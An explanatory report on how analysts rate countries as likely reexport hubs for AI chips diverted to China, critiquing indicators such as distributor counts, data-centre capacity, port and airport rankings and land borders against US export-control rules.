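# How Countries Are Rated as Likely Reexport Hubs for AI Chips

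## What a reexport hub is and why countries are rated

A reexport hub is a country that imports large quantities of goods and sends them on to other countries. Most of this trade is lawful, and ports such as Singapore and Dubai have relied on it for generations. In debates about AI chips, the high-performance processors on which companies train and run AI models, the term often suggests evasion of export controls. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but some reach Chinese buyers through a third country, meaning a country that goods pass through between the original exporter and the final destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls, cannot monitor every warehouse, so officials, chip sellers and researchers rate countries by how likely they are to serve as a route for restricted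 chips. A country rating can be a plain list, a set of tiers or a numerical score.

### How an AI server normally travels

Most customers buy AI chips inside servers, metal cabinets that combine several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) mentions a server from the American company Supermicro that holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus, known as original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), then build the chips into machines that they sell under their own brands.

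From there a server can reach its buyer in two ways. Large customers, typically cloud companies, order in bulk directly from Nvidia or a server maker. Smaller ones buy from a distributor, a company authorised by the chip maker to resell its products. Grunewald and Aird point out that buying directly allows bigger orders but involves stricter vetting of the buyer. Either way, the server should end up in a data centre and stay there for its working life. By then the chips have often legitimately crossed two or three borders and belonged to several companies, so a long route with many owners is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

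### Export, transit, transshipment, reexport, diversion

Suppose a server maker in California sells an eight-chip server to a data-centre company in the Philippines. The server is exported when it leaves the United States. The plane refuels in Tokyo with the crate still on board. This is transit, in which goods cross a country without entering its market. In Seoul, handlers move the crate to a second plane. This is transshipment, in which cargo changes carriers in a country along the way, often without clearing customs there. Neither Japan nor South Korea has imported the server, and US regulations treat the whole trip as an export to the Philippines. In Manila, the company clears the server through customs and installs it. Everything so far is legal, because an ordinary Philippine buyer needs no US licence for the server.

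A year later the company sells the server to a buyer in Shenzhen and flies it to China. This is a reexport, the shipment of imported goods from one foreign country to another. Without a licence from BIS it is also diversion, which means the goods have gone to a user or country they were not authorised for.

Diversion and reexport overlap, but most reexports are lawful, and diversion can happen without a reexport. For example, the Manila company might hand the server to a firm across the street whose parent company is Chinese. US regulations also control this kind of handover, known as a transfer (in-country). In 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that it would enforce licence requirements for firms with headquarters in China even when they are located elsewhere, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The crate might also be diverted in Seoul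 and never reach Manila, so an analyst would find no Philippine import record.

US lawyers use "reexport" more broadly than customs officers do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes "exports from abroad" among reexports, so a server shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to China would fall under the reexport rules.

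### Why a legal sale can turn into an illegal reexport

US jurisdiction over a chip continues after its sale. It also covers chips that have never been in the United States, through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote parts of its regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). What the holder may legally do with the chip depends on its destination and end user, both of which can change long after the sale. The California firm in the example may have checked its customer honestly and found no problem because none existed yet.

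Once the server is in Shenzhen, American officials can do little. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and sellers there trade them fairly openly. The third country is therefore the last place where an inspector, customs officer or suspicious distributor has a realistic chance of stopping the chips, which is the main practical reason for rating third countries.

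A Chinese company can run its models on chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip leaving Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, however, sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre giving companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200 chips. An unlicensed sale of that kind can break the law even if no chips are reexported to China. A rating built to find places that chips leave may miss the places where Chinese companies rent them, so its maker should decide beforehand which kind of place it is meant to find.

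### Which AI chips may go to China in late 2026

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI chip exports to China. The first controls, of October 7, 2022, stopped exports of chips about as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later, and Nvidia designed another reduced chip, the H20, to comply. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department required licences for the H20 as well in April 2025 but relented in July, after which China itself restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200.

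The January 2026 rule put this into effect. It turns on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the values it works on. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second can now qualify for sale to China. The H200, at about 15,800, fits. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has more than twice that and does not. The route matters as much as the chip:

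| Shipment | How BIS treats a licence application |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip from the United States to a user in China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| The same chip from any other country to China | Presumption of denial |
| A faster chip, such as the B200, to China from anywhere | Presumption of denial |
| H200-class or faster chip to a Chinese-headquartered company outside China | Presumption of denial |

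Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. For the first row, BIS requires the exporter to certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must enter the United States before they go to China, and they are subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entry.

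US approval has not led to a steady trade in chips with China. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer have reached the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issues its own import licences case by case and makes buyers keep most of the chips the US allows them to buy outside the mainland. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, AsiaOne reported, and Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was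 permanent.

An H200 in a Shenzhen data centre used to be good evidence of diversion. Now it may have arrived with a licence, and only its route can show whether it was diverted. A B200 there is still a strong sign of diversion. Hong Kong has historically been the main reexport hub for the mainland, but US export controls treat it as part of China. A chip that reaches Hong Kong has therefore already reached China, so the city is not rated as a third country. Grunewald and Aird also count Hong Kong as part of China.

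### Who rates countries, and for what

The US government makes the ratings with the most force behind them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) appear as destinations for which most buyers now need a licence. That is a rating with only two grades. BIS was not its sole author, or even its main one: the agency's own press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that federal documents have used for AI since an executive order of 2026.)

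Governments also have to decide where to send inspectors. An end-use check, an official visit to confirm who holds exported goods and what they are used for, takes staff and travel money, and BIS is short of both. Its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms while its duties have grown, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The likely profits from three smuggling cases reported in the press were more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. A rating used to assign inspections therefore needs to rank countries by priority, because a yes-or-no list wouldn't show which ones to visit first.

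Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors face the smaller, more frequent decision of which orders to examine more closely before shipping. The buyer's country is only one factor they can consider. In one case that Epoch AI cites, a $120 million order triggered a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff because of its size, regardless of the buyer's country. CNAS observes that AI chip companies typically lack defence firms' long experience with sensitive exports, which makes a ready-made country rating attractive to them. This lack of experience also makes their compliance officers more likely to adopt a rating designed for another purpose.

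Researchers rate countries mostly to advise the other two groups. The 2023 study by Grunewald and Aird included proposals for licence requirements in key third countries, programmes to verify end users in Southeast Asia and stricter checks by exporters. The consequences of a wrong rating depend on how it is used. A licence requirement burdens every honest buyer in the country, so a false positive (a legitimate country or shipment flagged as risky) does a lot of harm. An extra phone call about an order takes little effort, so a seller can use a much longer list.

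### Could, does, lets

"High-risk country" can mean that diversion could happen there, that it does happen there, or that the government lets it happen. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the confusion about ratings comes from mistaking one for another.

Countries can be rated by the opportunity they offer for diversion. Grunewald and Aird took this approach in 2023 because they thought only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, and there were hardly any cases to count. They used features of countries, such as demand for chips and busy cargo airports, to identify ten likely routes, and called the result tentative. A country can score high on these features and still have no smuggling.

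Evidence on whether diversion does happen comes from indictments, seizures and missing chips, but such cases come to light only where someone has looked. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted computing power has been discovered, so a country with no known cases may have no diversion or may not have investigated it. It can also be hard to assign a case to one country. Megaspeed, a cloud company under scrutiny over chips that are allegedly unaccounted for, is Singaporean, but its data centres are in Malaysia. Which country should get the worse rating depends on whether the rating measures where companies buy chips or where the servers are located.

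A country can have many recorded cases of diversion even if its government doesn't tolerate it. Singapore's authorities, for example, arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, one of the cases that CNAS lists. The arrests are evidence both that diversion runs through Singapore and that its government acts against it, but a rating that only adds up cases would count them against Singapore.

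In the November rule, BIS treats a country's diversion risk separately from its government's conduct. It lists five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which does not accuse their governments of anything. In a separate passage, it threatens "countries that tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system, but names none. BIS describes the risk less consistently, and later in the document it calls the five countries' "higher-than-normal" risk "unacceptable". Evidence could in principle show that a country's risk is higher than normal, but no indicator can determine whether it is unacceptable, because that depends on how much risk Washington decides to accept.

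## Distributors, data centres and local demand for chips

A rating of opportunity has to begin with whether someone in the country could obtain the chips. Grunewald and Aird thought obtaining them would usually be harder than moving them on to China, because so few companies make cutting-edge AI chips, and gave it somewhat more weight. They named four things that make covert buying easier: first local demand for AI chips, then weak rule of law, a government that favours China or stays neutral, and a large number of Chinese speakers.

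The demand indicator measures how much legitimate business an illegitimate chip order could blend into. If tiny companies in Laos suddenly ordered large numbers of H100s, Nvidia would probably look into them and might alert BIS. The same orders from Singapore, which had more than a thousand funded start-ups in 2022, would look ordinary. A busy AI industry therefore raises a country's score, even though most of that industry is presumably honest.

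### Four stand-ins for demand

Grunewald and Aird had no data on each country's imports of AI chips, which would be the obvious measure, so they used four substitutes, with figures from 2021 to 2023.

The broadest measure of local demand is the value of a country's imports of office and telecommunications equipment, taken from World Trade Organization figures for 2021. Grunewald and Aird expected countries that import a lot of electronics to be more developed, have more technically skilled workers and adopt new technology sooner. Singapore, Taiwan, Vietnam, Mexico and Malaysia were among the eleven candidates with substantial imports. But the category also includes phones and ordinary computers, and a country with many assembly plants imports components that nobody there will use. Grunewald and Aird note that Hong Kong imports electronics partly for manufacturing and partly for reexport.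 In any reexport hub, goods bound for other countries inflate the import figure and make local demand look higher than it is.

Private investment in AI is a closer measure of local demand for chips. The figures, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cover only the 15 leading countries in 2021, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Thailand and Laos are not on the list, so the figures cannot be used to distinguish between them. The figures also exclude government money, which is a serious gap in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia had ordered at least 3,000 H100s by August 2023 and was planning its own language models. Its national AI company, Humain, launched in 2025 with backing from the Saudi Public Investment Fund, according to The Sun Malaysia. Investment in one country can also pay for chips in another. In 2023, an Emirati group signed a $100 million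 deal for supercomputers to be located in the United States.

For data centres, Grunewald and Aird used the certificates that Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hold under an international information-security standard. These list the companies' sites. Google had data centres in India, Singapore, Taiwan, Brazil, Chile and Qatar. AWS had two in India and one each in six other countries, including Indonesia, Singapore and the UAE. The certificates are public and easy to compare, but they cover only two companies, and counting sites gives a small one the same weight as a huge one. The study also counted AWS "edge locations", which mostly keep copies of web content close to users and are a poor measure of demand for AI chips. Its lists of sites do not include Malaysia, now one of Asia's largest data-centre markets.

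### Counting distributors

The fourth measure is the number of distributors that Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD have authorised in each country. Distributors tend to open and survive where there are customers, so Grunewald and Aird treated the number of distributors as another sign of demand.

They counted the distributors in Nvidia's partner directory that listed Nvidia's own DGX servers, high-performance computing or "Compute" as a speciality. They counted each company once per country, even if it had several branches there. For AMD, they filtered the directory for "Pro graphics" and counted the entries for each country. The last column below gives their overall judgement, which they call a rough guess, of whether someone could feasibly buy AI chips covertly in each country.

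| Country | Nvidia | AMD | Total | Feasible to buy there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Singapore | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Malaysia | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Thailand | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Indonesia | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Vietnam | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 2 | Maybe |
| Mexico | 1 | 0 | 1 | Maybe |
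| Philippines | 1 | 0 | 1 | Maybe |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | 0 | 0 | 0 | Maybe |
| Laos | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

For comparison, China (with Hong Kong and Macau) had 13 distributors and Sweden had 3, as many as Singapore.

The AMD column is doubtful. AMD lists its Instinct processors, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips, separately from its Radeon PRO graphics, which are mainly for workstations, so a filter for "Pro graphics" may well have found sellers of the wrong product. Without AMD, Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE have two each, the same as Indonesia and Vietnam, and Kazakhstan has none. The Nvidia filter was also loose, because Nvidia's Compute speciality covers systems built around ordinary and networking processors as well as AI chips. When Grunewald and Aird spot-checked a Vietnamese distributor that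 supposedly offered DGX servers, they found no Nvidia product on its product page.

The numbers are so small that a single contract can change a country's rank. Ingram Micro (2021), a large international distributor, announced one agreement to sell Nvidia's computing products in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Hong Kong. If the directory listed the company in all five, that agreement added one to the totals of four candidate countries. The counts also go out of date quickly. On October 5, 2023, the day after the study came out, the Dubai company Mindware (2023) announced that it had become an Nvidia distributor for the Middle East and Africa and would offer DGX servers.

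The 2023 count of zero for Saudi Arabia was probably misleading even then. Nvidia had already authorised Ingram Micro's Dubai-based business to sell its AI and high-performance computing products there, according to Ingram Micro (2018). Ingram Micro (2022) added networking equipment and named Saudi Arabia again. The directory may have listed the company only under the UAE. The local presence has since grown. StorageNewsletter's *PNY Technologies Opens Office in Saudi Arabia* describes a new office from which PNY, a long-standing Nvidia partner, offers AI servers and chips. TD SYNNEX, another large distributor, also advertises its Gulf business as an Nvidia partner. Nvidia still directs buyers to a live partner directory, so anyone making a rating today can and should repeat the count before using the 2023 figures for the Gulf.

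### What the count leaves out

Even an up-to-date count of distributors would be a poor measure of volume. Distributors typically don't keep many AI chips or servers in stock, according to Grunewald and Aird, and a country's total counts a local dealer the same as a branch of a multinational. By contrast, two direct customers accounted for 22 and 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Together that is more than $77 billion. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists distributors as only one kind of direct customer, alongside server makers, cloud companies, AI developers and others.

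Laos, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia all had no distributors, yet Grunewald and Aird judged only Saudi Arabia a feasible place to buy. This was consistent with their statement that the distributor count was one of several considerations and not necessarily the most important. Saudi Arabia's large H100 order was better evidence of demand than any directory of distributors, since purchases that large do not depend on the number of local dealers. The Sun Malaysia reports that by late 2025, US officials had approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or the equivalent, each to Saudi Arabia's Humain and the Emirati company G42.

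Sales across borders make local demand even harder to judge, as Ingram Micro's Dubai business shows. The buyer's country can also differ from the country where the chips end up. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Many of Nvidia's server makers are Taiwanese, so heavy buying by Taiwanese companies mostly reflects demand elsewhere.

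A count of authorised sellers also covers only the first sale, and chips can be resold afterwards. Grunewald and Aird expected second-hand sales to stay small because companies tend to keep their chips while they are near the cutting edge. That was a reasonable guess for used equipment, but it doesn't cover a company that buys new servers to resell them and looks like any other customer to the distributor.

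Every country in the table with two or more Nvidia distributors got a "yes". This doesn't test the indicator, because the people who gave the ratings relied on the distributor counts. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, so its compliance officers have little reason to rank countries by number of distributors. Researchers without sales records can use the count to separate countries with an established market from those with almost none, but the difference between two distributors and three doesn't mean much.

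### The data-centre boom

In 2023 a large chip order from Bangkok or Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might still have surprised a seller. *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (Foo, 2026) gives figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield that show how much this has changed. Capacity is measured in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, and the pipeline consists of data centres under construction or planned.

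| Market | Pipeline, mid-2026 (MW) | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 3,088 | 28% |
| Sydney | 2,134 | 65% |
| Bangkok | 2,084 | 99% |
| Mumbai | 1,726 | 31% |
| Jakarta | 1,699 | 56% |

Operating data centre capacity is much less evenly spread, with 1,110 MW in Johor, 890 MW in Mumbai and only 134 MW in Bangkok. Johor has about eight times Bangkok's operating capacity but only one and a half times its pipeline, so a rating that looks ahead a few years would put the two much closer together than one based on operating capacity. The forward-looking rating would be less reliable if some projects are never built. Of the region's 26,455 MW pipeline, 21,691 MW is only planned, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *APAC Data Centre Update* (2026).

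Foo reports 1,039 MW of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia and 859 MW in Thailand, and expects both Malaysia and India to pass 2,000 MW of working capacity by 2028. In mid-2025 India had about 1,300 MW in operation and Singapore 1,000 MW, according to Caillavet (2025). The Gulf is building on a similar scale. G42 plans a 1,000 MW data centre for OpenAI in the UAE, which would match the capacity of all of Singapore in mid-2025. The Saudi communications ministry wants the kingdom to become a global hub for AI data centres by 2030, according to *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (MCIT, 2026).

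Thailand shows how poorly an older proxy can reflect such a change. Grunewald and Aird cited 2022 figures for start-ups that had raised more than $1 million. Thailand had 86, the fewest of the six Southeast Asian countries they listed. Four years later, it has more data-centre capacity under construction than any country in the region except Malaysia.

JLL, another property consultancy, put Malaysia's total data centre capacity at about 835 MW in November 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia on track to become one of Asia-Pacific’s largest data centre markets* (2025), but Cushman & Wakefield's growth rate implies that Johor alone had roughly 895 MW at the end of that year. The two firms probably count differently, so a rating should use figures from only one of them for all countries. Capacity figures also don't separate the power used for AI chips from the power used for other computing,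 such as a bank's servers. Site counts are cruder still. Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* gives 187 for Malaysia, but this includes planned data centres as well as working ones.

The data centre boom has made local demand a weaker indicator because so many candidate countries now score high on it. An order for several thousand chips would look ordinary in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, India, Saudi Arabia or the UAE, so demand no longer helps to distinguish between them, though it can still separate them from Laos. Data centre capacity may be more useful as a figure to compare with a country's chip imports than as a separate score.

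High local demand may also no longer hide reexports well. Grunewald and Aird noted that a sudden rise in a country's chip imports could attract investigators. Something similar has happened in Malaysia, where Nvidia now checks buyers more closely, according to Pinsent Masons, citing the *Financial Times*. The November 2026 licence requirement also covers most buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, however normal their orders look.

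The original argument still has some merit. According to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*, in May 2026 US authorities publicly named a Bangkok firm with ties to Thailand's national AI programme, alleging that it had helped divert Nvidia-powered servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies. If the allegation is true, the national programme may have made very large orders seem reasonable in a city with little working data-centre capacity. A rating based only on existing data centres would have missed this effect.

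### Chinese speakers as an indicator

Grunewald and Aird also recorded whether a substantial fraction of each country's people speak a Chinese language. They answered yes for Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan and no for the other 13 countries. They reasoned that smugglers who speak Chinese could perhaps operate and recruit more easily where they share a language with local people. They said the shared language was their only reason, and that they were not suggesting Chinese speakers are otherwise more inclined to smuggle or to help smugglers. They ranked this factor last, both for buying chips and for shipping them to China.

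There is little evidence even for that modest role. Grunewald and Aird cite figures on where people speak Chinese languages, but no smuggling case in which a shared language was decisive. They also don't say how large a "substantial fraction" is. The Philippines gets a "no" although more than a million people there speak Hokkien, and a smuggling ring needs only a few recruits, whatever their share of the population. But Hokkien and Mandarin are not mutually intelligible, so those speakers would be less useful to a Mandarin speaker from Beijing than their number suggests. Thailand also gets a "no", although it was the setting of the alleged multibillion-dollar diversion.

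The indicator could do more harm than its small weight suggests. Most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, as are millions of Malaysians. Once a seller's checklist, which won't include the study's disclaimer, treats Chinese speakers as a warning sign, employees can easily start applying it to customers' names, and honest buyers will face extra questions because of their ancestry. US rules do give sellers a reason to ask whether a buyer's parent company is headquartered in China, but that is a question about ownership. Fulcrum describes layers of holding companies that are registered in places such as the Cayman Islands and frequently reorganised. These can make ownership hard to trace, and sellers may then be tempted to rely on surnames instead.

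Dropping the language indicator would change the ratings very little. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan would still score high because each had at least three distributors and large electronics imports. Six of the nine countries that Grunewald and Aird judged feasible places to buy chips already had a "no" for language.

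## Cargo airports, sea ports and land borders

Someone who has bought AI chips in a third country still has to get them to China. Grunewald and Aird judged this step separately from the purchase, and the factor they ranked first was the amount of cargo a country's airports and container ports handle. They reasoned that customs officers can open only a small share of the goods at a very busy port or airport, so a shipment is less likely to be examined there than at a quiet one.

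### Do busy ports inspect less?

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Grunewald and Aird relied mainly on one export-controls expert, along with BIS guidance that transshipment hubs "pose special risks due to their large volumes" of traffic. They also cite a press report that 10 per cent of shipping containers are inspected. The report doesn't say whether customs officers or shipping companies inspect them, and a single average cannot show that the rate falls as traffic rises. Showing that would require comparing inspection rates at busy and quiet ports. A port with ten times the traffic may also have ten times the officers and scanners, in which case each crate would be just as likely to be inspected.

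Customs officers choose which crates to inspect by looking for anomalies in the paperwork, and a crate of servers that would stand out at a small port looks ordinary at a large one. This may be the stronger part of the argument that large ports make smuggling easier, but it depends more on what a port usually handles than on its total tonnage, which is why Grunewald and Aird also looked at electronics exports to China.

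Export enforcement experts have said that a lot of smuggled goods pass through Singapore. That could be true even if Singapore caught smugglers at the same rate as other countries, because so much cargo of all kinds passes through it. Cargo volume is a fair guide for an agency deciding where to post inspectors, since the agency cares about the total number of diverted shipments. It is little help to a seller who wants to know how likely a particular order from Singapore is to be diverted.

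### The rankings in 2023 and now

Grunewald and Aird called a cargo airport major if it was among the world's 20 busiest, and a port major if it was among the 50 busiest for containers. Three of their 16 countries had a major airport and twelve had a major port. The table shows their ranks alongside ranks for 2025. The 2025 airport ranks come from *World's Busiest Airports* (2026) by ACI World, the airports' trade association, and the 2025 port ranks come from Diario del Puerto's *World Container Ports Top 50* (2026). Where a country has several major ports, the table shows the busiest.

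| Country | Airport, 2022 | Airport, 2025 | Port, 2023 study | Port, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 16 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaysia | – | – | 13 | 10 |
| Taiwan | 7 | 9 | 17 | 23 |
| Thailand | – | – | 20 | 17 |
| Vietnam | – | – | 21 | 29 |
| Sri Lanka | – | – | 22 | 27 |
| Indonesia | – | – | 25 | 26 |
| India | – | – | 26 | 24 |
| Philippines | – | – | 37 | 34 |
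| Saudi Arabia | – | – | 39 | not listed |
| Brazil | – | – | 40 | 35 |
| Mexico | – | – | – | 50 |
| Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan | – | – | – | – |

Some of the changes in the port columns are not real. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia rises to 15th in global container handling rankings* (2024) reports that Saudi Arabia's main port, Jeddah, handled 5.58 million standard containers in 2023. That would put it in about 40th place in 2025, and Jeddah has grown since, so Diario del Puerto seems to have left it out by mistake. Vietnam's fall is also doubtful. The 2023 study counted three Vietnamese ports, but Diario del Puerto lists only one. Kuehne+Nagel's *Disruption reshapes the rankings rather than derailing growth*, a republished Lloyd's List analysis, describes strong growth at all three of Vietnam's big ports.

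Mexico now has a port that barely counts as major. Air Freight News' *AJOT's Top 100 Container Ports* (2026) lists Manzanillo at 3.89 million containers, the same figure as Diario del Puerto, and ranks it 53rd. World Bank totals for whole countries don't depend on whether a single port counts as major. In 2024 Mexico handled about 9.3 million containers, slightly more than the Philippines and clearly more than Saudi Arabia. Both of those countries had a "major port" in 2023 and Mexico did not, because its traffic is spread over more ports.

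The figures for the UAE went out of date within months. War in the Gulf nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz from March 2026, and traffic at Dubai's port, Jebel Ali, fell by more than 90 per cent in the second quarter, to 374,000 containers, according to Global Maritime Hub's *Geopolitical disruption reshapes global container port rankings*. The port dropped from 10th to 32nd in the rankings for the first half of the year. It is still a major port under the 2023 rule, but at its second-quarter pace it would handle only about 1.5 million containers a year, well under half of Manzanillo's traffic. Some of the cargo probably went to neighbouring ports. Volumes at one Jeddah terminal rose by nearly 79 per cent in the same half-year, according to Dubai Media Office's *DP World records highest-ever monthly throughput in Jeddah*, and PortCalls' *Shanghai port still busiest in H1 2026* reports that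 Colombo in Sri Lanka rose from 26th to 20th. The airport figures end in 2025, before the war, so Dubai's 11th place may also be out of date.

### Air, sea or land

An export enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that smugglers would most likely send AI chips by air, because air cargo is fast and convenient and the chips are small and light. Servers are much heavier, with Nvidia's eight-chip DGX H100 weighing 123 kg according to Grunewald and Aird.

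Servers are worth a lot for their weight. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a 2026 US case involving 750 servers worth about $170 million, or roughly $227,000 each. If they weighed about as much as a DGX H100, the cargo was worth around $1,800 per kilogram. Air freight at $10 per kilogram would have added about half a per cent to the price, so cost is no reason to prefer a ship. Nvidia also sells its newer Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72 that weigh well over a tonne. These cabinets are harder to load, but they weigh about the same per chip.

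Airport capacity isn't much of a constraint either. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. That would fill about 82,500 eight-chip H100 servers weighing some 10,000 tonnes in total, or about half a per cent of the 2.09 million tonnes of cargo that Singapore's airport handled in 2025 alone. An airport far outside the top 20 could handle that much. The top-20 cut-off, which was 1.59 million tonnes in 2025, therefore makes sense only as a measure of how well a busy airport hides a shipment, and the evidence for that, described above, is thin.

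Airport rank should count for more than port rank when rating hubs for AI chips. Sea freight still matters because smugglers could switch to it if airports inspected cargo more closely or if the equipment were too heavy for the available aircraft. But giving airports more weight doesn't help much unless the cut-offs also change. Only three of the 16 countries pass the airport test, and all three also pass the port test, as do most of the others.

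Grunewald and Aird's ratings hardly match the results of the port test. They rated five of the twelve countries with a major port, and two of the four without one, as feasible places to ship from. Taiwan has the busiest cargo airport of the group but got only a "maybe", while Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam got a "yes" without a major airport. As with the distributor counts, Grunewald and Aird treated the port and airport tests as only part of the evidence.

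### Land borders

China has land borders with 14 countries, five of which are among the 16 that Grunewald and Aird rated: India, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam. Kazakhstan and Pakistan are the only countries that got a "yes" for shipping despite having neither a major port nor a major airport. Grunewald and Aird don't explain each verdict, but their reasons are fairly clear from the rest of the study. Both governments are on good terms with Beijing, and both countries did poorly on an international corruption index, with Kazakhstan joint 101st and Pakistan 140th out of 180. The study also cites reports of corrupt border guards and an incompetent customs service in Kazakhstan.

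The other reason is that Grunewald and Aird assumed the Chinese state would support or approve large-scale smuggling, so Chinese border officers would not get in the way. That would leave only the neighboring country's checks, and countries generally control goods leaving less strictly than goods arriving. Without that assumption, the land route looks much harder, because they thought China's own controls were the main obstacle to smuggling across its land borders. China has been building walls along its borders with Vietnam, Laos and Myanmar to keep out drugs and people. The assumption is also less safe than it was in 2023, because China now restricts imports of some Nvidia chips.

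The two verdicts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Grunewald and Aird ranked cargo volume and electronics exports as more helpful to shipping than political alignment and the rule of law, yet alignment and weak rule of law seem to have decided both verdicts. Laos also borders China, has joined its Belt and Road infrastructure programme and did worse than Kazakhstan on the corruption index, but it got only a "maybe".

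Trucks are a slow way to move chips over medium and long distances, but the delay is small over short ones. The drive from Hanoi to Shenzhen, for example, takes about 17 hours. Accidents and bad weather also delay trucks, and many roads near China's borders are rough. Thieves can reach a truck more easily than an aircraft, though Grunewald and Aird expected loss and damage to be a minor problem. They expected rail to be faster and more reliable than road, but they did not study it in detail and did not know how strictly officials inspect trains. This is a significant gap for Kazakhstan, which freight trains between China and Europe regularly cross.

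A yes-or-no entry for "borders China" does not distinguish a busy railway from a mountain road like Pakistan's, which crosses the Karakoram mountains at about 4,700 metres. Better measures would be the number of crossings open to freight and the tonnage each carries towards China.

Grunewald and Aird ruled out Kazakhstan and Pakistan as places to buy AI chips, so both would matter mainly as the last stop on a longer route to China. For example, a server bought in Dubai might enter China from Kazakhstan. Scoring each country separately can easily miss such a route.

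### Well-run countries have the biggest ports

The main weakness of all these measures is that they capture ordinary trade capacity, most of which is in well-run trading countries. Of the 20 busiest cargo airports in 2025, six were in the United States, four were in China, counting Hong Kong, and Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Britain had one each. The other five were Doha, Taipei, Dubai, Singapore and Istanbul. Frankfurt passes the airport test as easily as Singapore does. Grunewald and Aird left Germany off the 2023 list because they had assumed from the start that chips were unlikely to go through Western countries. The airport test is therefore useful only after someone has shortened the list by judgement, and that judgement can be wrong. Doha handled more cargo in 2025 than Taipei, Dubai or Singapore, but Qatar is not among the 16 countries.

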